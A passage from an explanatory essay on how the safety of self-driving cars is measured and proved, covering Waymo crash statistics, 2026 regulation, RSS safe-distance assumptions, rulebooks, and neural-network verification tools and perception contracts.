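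Choosing which crashes to count involved judgement, but the most obvious bias makes Waymo look worse. The human figures include only crashes that police recorded, while the Waymo figures include every crash that should have been reported.

The study has other, more important limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The study therefore provides no evidence about freeway driving, though leaving freeways out may not make Waymo look better, since human drivers could well crash less per mile on them than on city streets. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. This makes the 81% figure for injuries look better than it should, but doesn't affect the 68% figure for all crashes.

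The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A self-driving car that beats this average might still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver.

The study also can't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At 30 miles per hour, 50 million miles is about 1.7 million hours. Even with no deaths in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.8 deaths per million hours, which is higher than the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for human drivers.

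Crash rates for companies other than Waymo are unknown because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, according to IIHS. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems in the second half of 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), but nobody can turn that number into a rate without the mileage. Teoh and colleagues admit that reading every crash description by hand won't work for much longer because the fleets are growing too fast.

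### Failures that the average hides

The same month that IIHS published its results, Amy Stillman reported in Bloomberg's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving. Its cars had driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

On July 8, two weeks before the study came out, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about emergency scenes. It had found cars driving straight into active scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, denied that these were rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system can't do part of its job even when nothing has broken. His letter doesn't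 give the number of incidents, so it doesn't show how often they happen or how human drivers compare.

A low crash rate is compatible with all of this. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the incident usually doesn't appear in crash statistics. Those statistics also omit an ambulance arriving four minutes late, even if the patient dies.

When rare situations do lead to crashes, they also have little effect on the average crash rate. Suppose human drivers crash at the same rate everywhere, and an automated car has 70% fewer crashes on ordinary roads but 20 times as many at emergency scenes. If one mile in 10,000 passes such a scene, the car still has 69.8% fewer crashes overall, even though firefighters at those scenes face 20 times the risk.

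The construction zones show a different weakness. The IIHS study covered years when Waymo's cars stayed off freeways, so those 50 million miles could not show how the cars would behave in freeway construction zones. Waymo then expanded to freeways, which are outside the operational design domain where the record was collected.

Each of these failures would violate an always-hold rule such as "never pass a school bus while its stop sign is out," even if no one was hurt.

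Some campaigners support a rule with two requirements. Averaged over all the conditions it is designed for, an automated vehicle should be at least ten times as safe as a human driver, and there should be no operational design domain in which it is less safe than one. Marco Conner of Families for Safe Streets, a group that supports crash victims, describes this rule in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. By the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars are about three times better than human drivers for all crashes and about five times better for injuries, so they would fail the first requirement. Whether they would pass the second depends on how finely regulators divide up the domains. If "near a stopped school bus" is its own domain, almost no fleet has driven enough miles in it for crash counts to prove anything.

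Another opinion article in Streetsblog therefore calls for direct tests of unusual situations. Manufacturers would have to list the conditions in which normal driving rules conflict with emergency directions or temporary road layouts, and show what the car does in each. They would also have to define what a remote operator may tell a stuck car to do. As with other scenario tests, the list may be incomplete, but it would at least have included school buses and fire engines.

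### Safety cases

A safety case can combine a proof with a crash record, since each covers hazards the other misses. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

The manufacturer starts with a main claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in Phoenix, in dry weather, on roads with limits up to 45 miles per hour". It breaks this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each:

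| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner keeps a safe distance | A machine-checked proof |
| The brakes are as strong as the proof assumes | Track tests with worn tyres |
| Drivers ahead rarely brake harder than the proof assumes | Recordings of local traffic |
| The car detects pedestrians in time | Measured miss rates, by lighting and distance |
| The car stops for school buses | Track tests and reports from the fleet |
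| The company finds and fixes new problems | Audits of its staff and procedures |

The first three rows show that when a safety case includes a formal proof, each assumption of the theorem becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

The manufacturer writes its own safety case, so it has a strong incentive to make the argument persuasive, and the case leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of. An assessor can check the evidence for each claim in the table, but it is much harder to notice a missing hazard. If the engineers in Phoenix had never thought about fire hoses lying across the road, their safety case could have looked complete without mentioning them.

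### What regulators ask for

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules come in two versions that share a technical core. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog that summarised the drafts in May, the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, such as Japan and members of the EU. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each of those countries must start a process to adopt some or all of it, or explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA counts Britain among the rules' strong supporters, and the United States voted for them.

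Both versions centre on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a higher standard than the human average in the IIHS study. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and an authority or designated assessor reviews it. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks, and must keep monitoring its cars after they go on sale.

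According to a record on the website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This lets the rules cover very different systems, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the rules as the start of an evolving framework but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

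American law requires NHTSA's vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, with objective test procedures. In March 2026 the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving that would meet these conditions. Morrison told Stillman in July that the agency would first ask for comments to help identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. He wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency is also drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

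Until those standards exist, NHTSA relies mainly on investigations and recalls. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up on crash reports, including those about driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. In the letter about emergency scenes, it told developers to focus their resources on the problem and said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It also threatened enforcement against developers that don't address significant safety concerns.

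Neither the UN rules nor NHTSA's plans require a mathematical proof. The UN rules require a system to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects", which sounds like an always-hold rule, but a manufacturer supports its claim of compliance with arguments and tests. It could include a theorem in its safety case, but the assessor would then have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions hold on the roads where the car will drive. NHTSA's requirement for objectivity may suit formal rules better, because testers who check the same recorded run against a rule in signal temporal logic all get the same verdict.

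## Do the assumptions behind the proofs hold on real roads?

Some sceptics doubt that an assessor could ever check a theorem's assumptions well enough for the theorem to matter.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic model of the physical world. Even if we knew all the rules of physics, someone would still have to measure the starting state of everything relevant. He uses driverless cars as his test case. They are simpler than most of the systems people hope to verify, and companies have spent heavily on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

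Dickson's argument is strongest against proofs that need a complete model. The proof about braking for a wall assumes only that the brakes will always reach a certain deceleration, whatever the chemistry of the tyres. A crude model can still support a proof if it allows everything that really happens, but it is hard to make sure that it does.

Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, replies to Dickson that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are given. This is a good answer for the car's own computer and brakes, but not for the driver ahead or a child on the pavement, whose behaviour engineers can't design.

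Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related objection to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a framework with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. He argues that this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

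A safety proof for a car can still be useful if it relies on an assumption about how hard vans brake, because people can measure that. But the assumption "no van brakes harder than 8 m/s²" covers every van, so a single van that brakes harder makes it false.

### "Modulo assumptions"

David Manheim defended provable safety for cars in a 2024 LessWrong forum post now called *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. He proposed running the driving software on a verified operating-system core, using simple verified code to hold a neural network to the RSS rules, and estimating sensor failures by ordinary reliability engineering. He originally wrote that if other cars followed the law, such a car would have accidents only when its sensors were wrong.

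One critic called this a total misrepresentation. The road might be slippery, the software might misread the road layout from accurate sensor data, or an obstruction might force cars off the marked road. The critic accepted that the RSS paper contains valid proofs, but said they were about a toy world, and that getting from there to the real world was the whole difficulty. (The critic also complained that RSS ignores pedestrians. That was wrong, though the critic still considered the paper's treatment of them cursory.)

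Manheim changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents, and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, illegal acts, meteors and lightning. The critic was right about the original sentence, and even the new one claims too much. If the car following a van at 20 m/s keeps the RSS distance of 29.35 metres, and the van brakes on dry tarmac while the car hits a patch of ice and can slow at only 3 m/s², the car runs into the van at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). This happens even though its sensors are accurate and nobody has broken the law. Manheim answered that slippery roads belong with the failures that reliability engineering estimates, but then the guarantee depends on a measured rate of ice as well as on the sensors.

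"Cause" has problems of its own. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city should have salted.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised a more general objection in the same discussion. He distinguished familiar random error, which he considers a solved problem, from a system's ignorance of kinds of things it has never encountered. A car can be cautious about a new object only if it recognises that the object is new, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will. The problem also affects prediction, because toddlers, deer and riders of new electric devices all move differently. He concluded that safety cannot be proved in an open world, where new kinds of things keep appearing.

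Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it undermines the narrower aim of a car that doesn't cause crashes. He compared that aim to writing code that is immune to every known technical attack, which is worth doing even though a con artist can still talk an employee out of a password. The comparison is fair for collisions that RSS covers but weaker for a hazard that the car's designers never considered, because the car might well cause the resulting crash itself.

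Dietterich also suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked this and added "modulo assumptions" to his title. The new name is more accurate, but a car can be provably safe modulo assumptions and still crash often if the assumptions often fail.

### How much real roads vary

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what RSS has to assume about braking. Their criticisms are unlikely to come from hostility to RSS, because Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the research and employed one of the three.

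The car ahead may stop faster than expected for many reasons. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or stickier tyres, or a boulder may fall in front of it. Most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. The car behind may also brake worse than expected because its brakes are hot or wet, or because it is going downhill. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning and have less left for stopping. Knowing the average road conditions isn't enough either, since the front car's tyres may be on a cleared strip while those of the car behind are on ice half a metre to the side.

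Hasuo deals with freak events by adding a "no comet" assumption to his proof, and notes that none of the RSS principles corresponds to it. That is a reasonable way to handle comets. Ice is too common to exclude in the same way, so the limits have to allow for it, and the cost is large. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second:

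| Braking that the rear car can count on | Front car brakes at up to 0.6 g | Up to 1 g | Over 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g (ice) | 674 m | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.3 g | 79 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 g | 19 m | 41 m | 72 m |

In the last column, the front car in effect stops instantly. A single set of limits that covered every road would require a gap of 727 metres even in dry summer weather.

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Each has its own limits and its own proof, and the car switches between them as conditions change. Near a bridge in freezing weather, it would switch to the limits for ice before detecting any. If a ball rolled into the road, the car would slow sharply in case a child followed.

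Within each micro-ODD the proof is absolute, so the only uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right micro-ODD. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say that this moves the problem again, but the problem is now easier to work on because engineers can test how often a car mistakes an icy road for a dry one. Koopman and colleagues reject the simpler option of using a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, saying this "simply buries the problem".

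The original RSS formula requires b_min to be below b_max. This may no longer hold if the limits are tailored so that the car assumes weak brakes for a particular lorry ahead. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case.

### Choosing the numbers

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values for a software library that implements RSS. It gives 8 m/s² as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead, which is a rule of thumb from German driving schools. It also acknowledges that modern cars can reach 12 m/s². The assumption is therefore false for some cars on the road.

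Raising the limit to 12 would add little to the safe distance in a city. At 50 km/h, with Intel's other values, the distance would grow from 41 metres to 45. But the extra distance increases with the square of the speed, and at 30 m/s it is almost 19 metres.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses quite different values to find dangerous moments in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. It sets the rear car's braking so that the safe distance roughly matches another German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres (50 metres at 100 km/h). The same RSS formula then gives very different results:

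| | Intel | *Temporal Logic Formalisation* |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of the rear car | 1 s | 0.6 s |
| Greatest acceleration while responding | 3.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Least braking by the rear car | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 0.2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Resulting safe distance at 50 km/h | 41 m | 21 m |

The figures for sideways acceleration differ by a factor of 7.5. Intel wants cars 2 metres wide to be able to pass each other in lanes 3 metres wide, which leaves half a metre between each car and its lane line. It also allows other drivers two seconds to respond. A driver who drifts at 0.2 m/s² for two seconds and then corrects moves exactly half a metre sideways. At 1.5 m/s², she would move 3 metres before she responded. Intel's limit is therefore based on the space available in a lane, and a driver who swerves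 could easily exceed it.

Neither set of values comes from measuring how hard people brake or swerve, though other researchers have used recorded traffic for this. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) lists one study that used highD to choose lengthways and sideways limits, and another that calibrated RSS for cars cutting in. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of other vehicles, estimates limits such as maximum braking from how nearby vehicles have been driving. This makes its forecasts more realistic and less cautious, but the estimates have the same weakness as the driver-by-driver predictions of Yang and colleagues, because a driver who has been gentle may suddenly brake hard.

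There is also disagreement about what the RSS values should represent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which each society could adjust. On this view, a limit of 8 m/s² defines reasonable braking, so a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² has broken the rule but hasn't shown that it is wrong. That works for assigning blame, but a passenger who wants to know whether she will be hurt needs the limit to reflect how hard drivers actually brake.

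### What recorded traffic shows

A common objection to safe distances is that other drivers will move into the gap, and will do so again each time the automated car drops back to restore it. Althoff and Lösch tested this in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using recordings of 8,543 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and a stretch of US Highway 101, made during two morning rush hours in 2005.

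They imagined that each recorded vehicle was automated, drove exactly as its human driver had, and differed only in reacting faster. They then calculated whether it could have stopped if the vehicle ahead had braked fully at 8 m/s². They allowed humans 2 seconds to react and machines 0.3. The table gives the share of gaps that were too short, leaving out gaps more than five times the safe distance:

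| Situation | Boulevard, human | Boulevard, machine | Highway, human | Highway, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following in a lane | 51.6% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Just after another vehicle merges in front | 48.3% | 10.6% | 78.6% | 14.1% |

Most following gaps were unsafe for human drivers, but an automated car could keep nearly all of them safely, so it wouldn't need to leave large gaps that encourage other drivers to cut in. The results were nearly the same for machine reaction times of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

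However, Althoff and Lösch assume that both cars brake equally well, at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, a following car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of only 6 metres. If it can count on only 5 m/s² of braking, as in the earlier RSS example, while the car in front still brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 21 metres, and many more of the recorded gaps would be too short. Faster reactions help a great deal, but the near-perfect figures also depend on an optimistic assumption about braking.

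The merging figures matter most for RSS, which assumes other drivers won't cut in recklessly. Even with fast reactions and strong brakes, about one merge in nine on the boulevard and one in seven on the highway left the car behind with too little room. People also merged into gaps that were already unsafe. Until the gap reopened, the car behind had no safety guarantee. These weren't crashes, since a crash would also have required the merging driver to brake hard during that time. Althoff and Lösch think the car behind could reduce the number of unsafe merges by slowing as soon as a merge begins, but they consider full braking to restore the gap unreasonable.

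*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how far drivers in recordings from the United States fell short of a three-second following distance. The average was around 10%. This average is weak evidence about worst-case limits, because many drivers following slightly too closely could produce the same figure as a few following dangerously closely.

Replaying crashes would show whether real collisions involve drivers who exceeded the limits the proofs assume. Mobileye analysed NHTSA's crash types to work out who would be to blame in each, but this doesn't settle the question because a type such as "the vehicle ahead brakes" includes both gentle and violent braking.

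### Caution against traffic flow

Wider limits make each car take up more road. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the inventors of RSS, warns that overly defensive driving would block traffic and limit how many automated cars could be deployed.

Longer safe distances reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 4.5 metres long and travels at 50 km/h, about 1,960 cars an hour can pass a point with the 21-metre gap, and about 1,090 with Intel's 41 metres. At 90 km/h, the 727-metre gap that covers ice would allow only 123 cars an hour, compared with about 2,000 at 41 metres. These figures are upper limits for a lane full of identical cars, and they don't measure what happens when a few cautious cars join human traffic.

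Much of Intel's 41 metres comes from assuming that the rear car may be accelerating hard when the car ahead starts to brake. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues call RSS overly conservative and replace the assumed maximum acceleration with a less pessimistic value. They tested both versions on freeway driving recorded in Shanghai. According to *eRSS-RAMP*, the modified version uses the car's acceleration from a moment earlier and adds a gap to keep when stationary. For a car holding a steady 50 km/h, with Intel's other values unchanged, the 41 metres would shrink to 26 plus the stationary gap, which is close to what the half-the-speedometer rule requires.

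The change is sound only if the car doesn't speed up while responding. Its own controller could enforce that, which makes this a much safer assumption than one about another driver. But Intel decided against a similar idea because a car can gain speed without being commanded to, for instance on a slope, and because the distance would apply whatever the car was programmed to do if regulators adopted the formula. Intel instead suggests assuming that cars don't accelerate past the speed limit, which has much the same effect for a car already travelling at that limit.

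### Rules that need exceptions

Some always-hold rules fail even when everyone drives well, because they conflict with other rules. Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow lane with a solid line beside it, and its driver is kneeling by a wheel. A car behind it must not cross the line, pass close to a pedestrian, or block the road, but it can't obey all three rules. Mehdipour and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work against excluding every path that leaves the lane, since the car may need one in an emergency.

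Engineers could write an exception into the rule, such as "never cross a solid line unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane", but they would then need another for fallen trees and another for a police officer waving traffic across. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority, where each rule measures how badly a drive violates it. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used this approach on the cars of the developer nuTonomy.

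Suppose the rulebook for the broken-down van has four rules, with the most important on the left:

| Plan | Hits someone? | Passes within 1 metre of a pedestrian? | Blocks the road for over 30 seconds? | Crosses the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | No | No | Yes | No |
| Squeeze past in the lane | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cross the line | No | No | No | Yes |

Crossing the line is best because it breaks only the least important rule. If an oncoming lorry would hit the car, crossing becomes the worst plan, and the car waits.

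The rules must be ranked carefully. Suppose "reach the destination" replaced the rule about blocking the road. The car would wait behind the van forever if this goal ranked below the rule against crossing the solid line, but could cross whenever doing so saved a second if it ranked above. The 30-second limit avoids both problems, but someone had to choose that number.

A rulebook also doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two rules can be equally important or not comparable. If one plan breaks only the first of two incomparable rules and another breaks only the second, the rulebook doesn't rank either plan above the other. How to rank the rules is as much a social question as an engineering one. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a study that collected crowdsourced judgements on 92 traffic scenarios and used them to compare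 a rulebook with models that had learned priorities from data.

Ranking changes what "always" means. An ordinary rule says that on every drive, the car never crosses a solid line. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a pass/fail test for ranked rules, under which a drive fails if another possible drive would have broken only less important rules. The claim to prove then becomes:

for all drives, there is no alternative that breaks only lower-ranked rules

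When the rules are ranked, a recording of the car crossing a solid line is a counterexample only if someone can also show a better plan that the car could have followed. This is harder to check than the recording alone, which would be enough for an always-hold rule, and the result depends on which alternatives the checker considers. The top-ranked rule is closest to an always-hold rule, because the car may break it only when it has no plan that keeps it. Engineers can therefore still try to prove "never cause a collision" outright and use the ranking to determine when the car may cross a solid line.

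### Which data would settle the dispute

Data cannot prove that every driver will stay within a limit, but it can show how often drivers exceed it, which would turn a proof into an estimate of risk. Suppose that in a million hours of driving, the vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed 10 times while the car is at its minimum distance, the car's own brakes fall short 5 times when it needs them, and perception makes a dangerous error twice. If the theorem has no other assumptions, the car can run into the vehicle ahead at most 17 times in those hours, because each such crash requires at least one of these failures. This upper bound holds even if the failures tend to happen together.

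Estimating rates this low takes far more traffic data than researchers have used. If each of the 8,543 vehicles in Althoff and Lösch's data was in view for a minute, the recordings contain about 142 vehicle-hours. Even if nobody had exceeded a limit, the rule of three would show only that people do so less than about once every 47 vehicle-hours. Fleets of automated cars could collect millions of hours, but they would need to record the gap, the braking and the road surface together, because hard braking matters most when the car behind is close and the road is slippery.

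An Arizona project aims to set values for safety measures from existing recordings of ordinary American drivers. It will look for the "best representative values", according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*. If that means typical values, they will be better suited to measuring everyday driving than to a proof, because many drivers exceed them.

To measure the drawbacks of caution, a company could run the same cars on the same streets, alternating weekly between two sets of limits, and compare journey times, how often people cut in, and how often the cars are hit from behind. Unlike a replay of old recordings, this would include other drivers' reactions.

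Settling the disagreement between Manheim and Dietterich would require crash investigations. For each crash, investigators would reconstruct the speeds, gaps and braking to determine which of the theorem's assumptions had failed. If nearly every crash involved a failed assumption, such as the braking limit, engineers could work on reducing those failures, as Manheim hopes. If many involved something the model never included, the list of assumptions would be a poor guide to risk, and Dietterich's objection would apply to cars in practice as well as in principle. Investigators should also include failures without a collision, since the robotaxis that drove into emergency scenes in 2026 may not have broken any limit on braking or distance.

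## Can learned perception be brought inside the proof?

People can measure how hard vans brake, so they can at least argue about whether 8 m/s² is the right limit. The proofs also assume that the car knows where everyone else is, which is hard even to state precisely for a car that relies on neural networks. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an automatic braking system that detects obstacles in camera images.

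For the whole system, the rule is simply that the car must keep a safe distance from every other road user. The matching rule for the network would be "detect every pedestrian". Stating that in logic would require a formula that is true of every image showing a pedestrian and false of all other images. Seshia and colleagues consider such a formula extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. A formula for an upright shape with two legs would leave out a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a van, but include a life-size poster of a person at a bus stop. Replacing the network with hand-written code wouldn't help, because a proof about the code would need the same formula.

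Engineers use labelled photographs instead. Even with a hundred thousand photographs, the labels specify the right answer only for those photographs, not for new images from the camera.

The missing definition also blocks the usual way of verifying large systems, which is to prove each component correct and then combine the results. Zenseact's proof, for instance, assumes that another component correctly determines where the car must stop. If that component uses camera images, nobody can prove it correct without first defining what counts as a correct output for each image.

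Some researchers have tried to get around this by proving a weaker property of the network, one they can write down. Others start from the rule for the whole car and work backwards to find how accurate perception has to be.

### Local robustness

The weaker property is usually local robustness. Take one image, x₀, that a person has already labelled and the network classifies correctly. The claim is:

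for all images x in which every pixel value is within ε of its value in x₀: the network gives x the same label as x₀

This needs only one labelled picture, not a definition of a pedestrian. The set of images can be huge. One group of problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and sets ε to one brightness step out of 255. Each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can then stay the same or change by one step in either direction, so a single proof covers up to 10^1465 images.

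All of those images look the same to a person. If the pedestrian in x₀ takes half a step to the left, the pixels along her outline change by far more than one brightness level, and the proof no longer applies. Another group of problems concerns small camera movements in indoor robotics, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 20 m/s travels in half a millionth of a second.

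Compare the claim that such proofs establish with the one that a safe car needs:

- for all x₀ in a test set, for all x close to x₀: the label stays the same
- for all scenes with a pedestrian, for all images the camera could take of them: the network reports a pedestrian

Proving the first claim for more test images doesn't lead to the second. No useful network can be locally robust around every image. A long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road. If none of these changes altered the label, both pictures would get the same label. The label therefore has to change somewhere in the series, and deciding where it should requires the definition that nobody can write.

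A network can also be robust but wrong. If it mistakes a cyclist for a signpost in an image and in every slightly altered version of it, that consistency does not make the car safer.

### Exact search

Many networks consist of neurons that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If each neuron is fixed as "on" (positive sum) or "off" (zero or negative sum), the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output.

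An exact search works through the combinations of neurons being on or off, ruling out as many as it can. Reluplex, an influential tool from 2017, applied this method to networks that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, so there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

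One of the competition's test sets shows why no known method is fast on every network. It is based on 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)". For each formula, a program builds a small ReLU network that can produce a particular output only if the formula has a solution. A tool that could quickly settle every question about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, which no known method can do for every formula.

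3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems, and nobody has found one. Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete too, since anyone who knows which ReLUs are on and which are off can check it quickly. Like undecidability, NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier.

### Bound propagation

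Most of the leading tools now calculate ranges instead of trying every combination. Take a neuron with output ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum 2x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, which gives 1.2, and highest when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.4, which gives 1.8. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output must lie in [1.2, 1.8]. The tool passes this range to the next layer and continues until it reaches the network's final output.

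The ranges can become too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), which lies in [2.2, 2.8], and the network subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. Using only the two ranges, the tool calculates that the result is between 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 and 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6. But the x₁ terms cancel, so the result is 2x₂, which is between 0.8 and 1.2. The tool would fail to prove that the result is always above 0.5, although this is true.

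Better tools keep the formulas as well as the ranges, so they can account for the cancellation. They still have to approximate any neuron that could be either on or off. If its sum z could be anywhere from −1 to 3, they enclose ReLU between two straight lines, and the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 this line allows an output of 0.75, while the real output is 0.

This is also over-approximation, and it produces the same false alarms as it does for vehicles. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the input range, or treats one neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, and recalculates each half. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

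### What the tools could handle in 2026

The competition took place in July 2026, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems and produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It and two other tools solved all 186 aircraft problems, each with a time limit of about two minutes.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. Several sets of problems involved images or collision avoidance:

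| Task | Network | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten properties of the advice |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, images up to 64 × 64 pixels | The label survives small changes to every pixel |
| Detecting objects | Simplified version of a standard detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the same object |
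| Estimating the distance to a vehicle | 0.5 to 68 million parameters, 5 inputs | The estimate stays close to the distance requested from an image generator |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million parameters, about 150,000 inputs | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The 94% depends on which problems people propose. One set of 60 used networks trained for robustness, and the winner solved only 38. One of those networks classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 66%, even with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels. For larger networks, one competitor can use conformal prediction, which gives a probability instead of a proof.

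Proving that a network is robust to small changes in familiar images gives little evidence of how it will perform on unfamiliar scenes. One of the traffic-sign networks, trained on German signs, recognised 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese signs of the same types.

Verification tools have bugs too. A late coding error caused one tool to give 955 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and even the winner gave one incorrect answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool's code.

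### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and his colleagues start from the controller instead of the image. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares their idea to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If it is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit. The method has three steps:

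1. Assume perception is perfect, and prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe.
2. Work out how wrong perception can be before that proof fails. The acceptable range is the perception contract.
3. Test or prove that the network's estimates stay within the range.

Suppose a car has 0.7 metres to spare on each side when it is in the middle of its lane. A network estimates how far the car is from the middle, and at every step the controller moves the car back by half that estimate. With perfect perception, the offset halves each time. If the true offset is p and the estimate is q, the next offset is p − q/2, which stays within 0.7 metres if

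2(p − 0.7) ≤ q ≤ 2(p + 0.7)

With positions to the right counted as positive, the contract is:

| True offset (m) | Acceptable estimates (m) |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | −2.8 to 0 |
| 0 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
| 0.35 | −0.7 to 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 to 2.8 |

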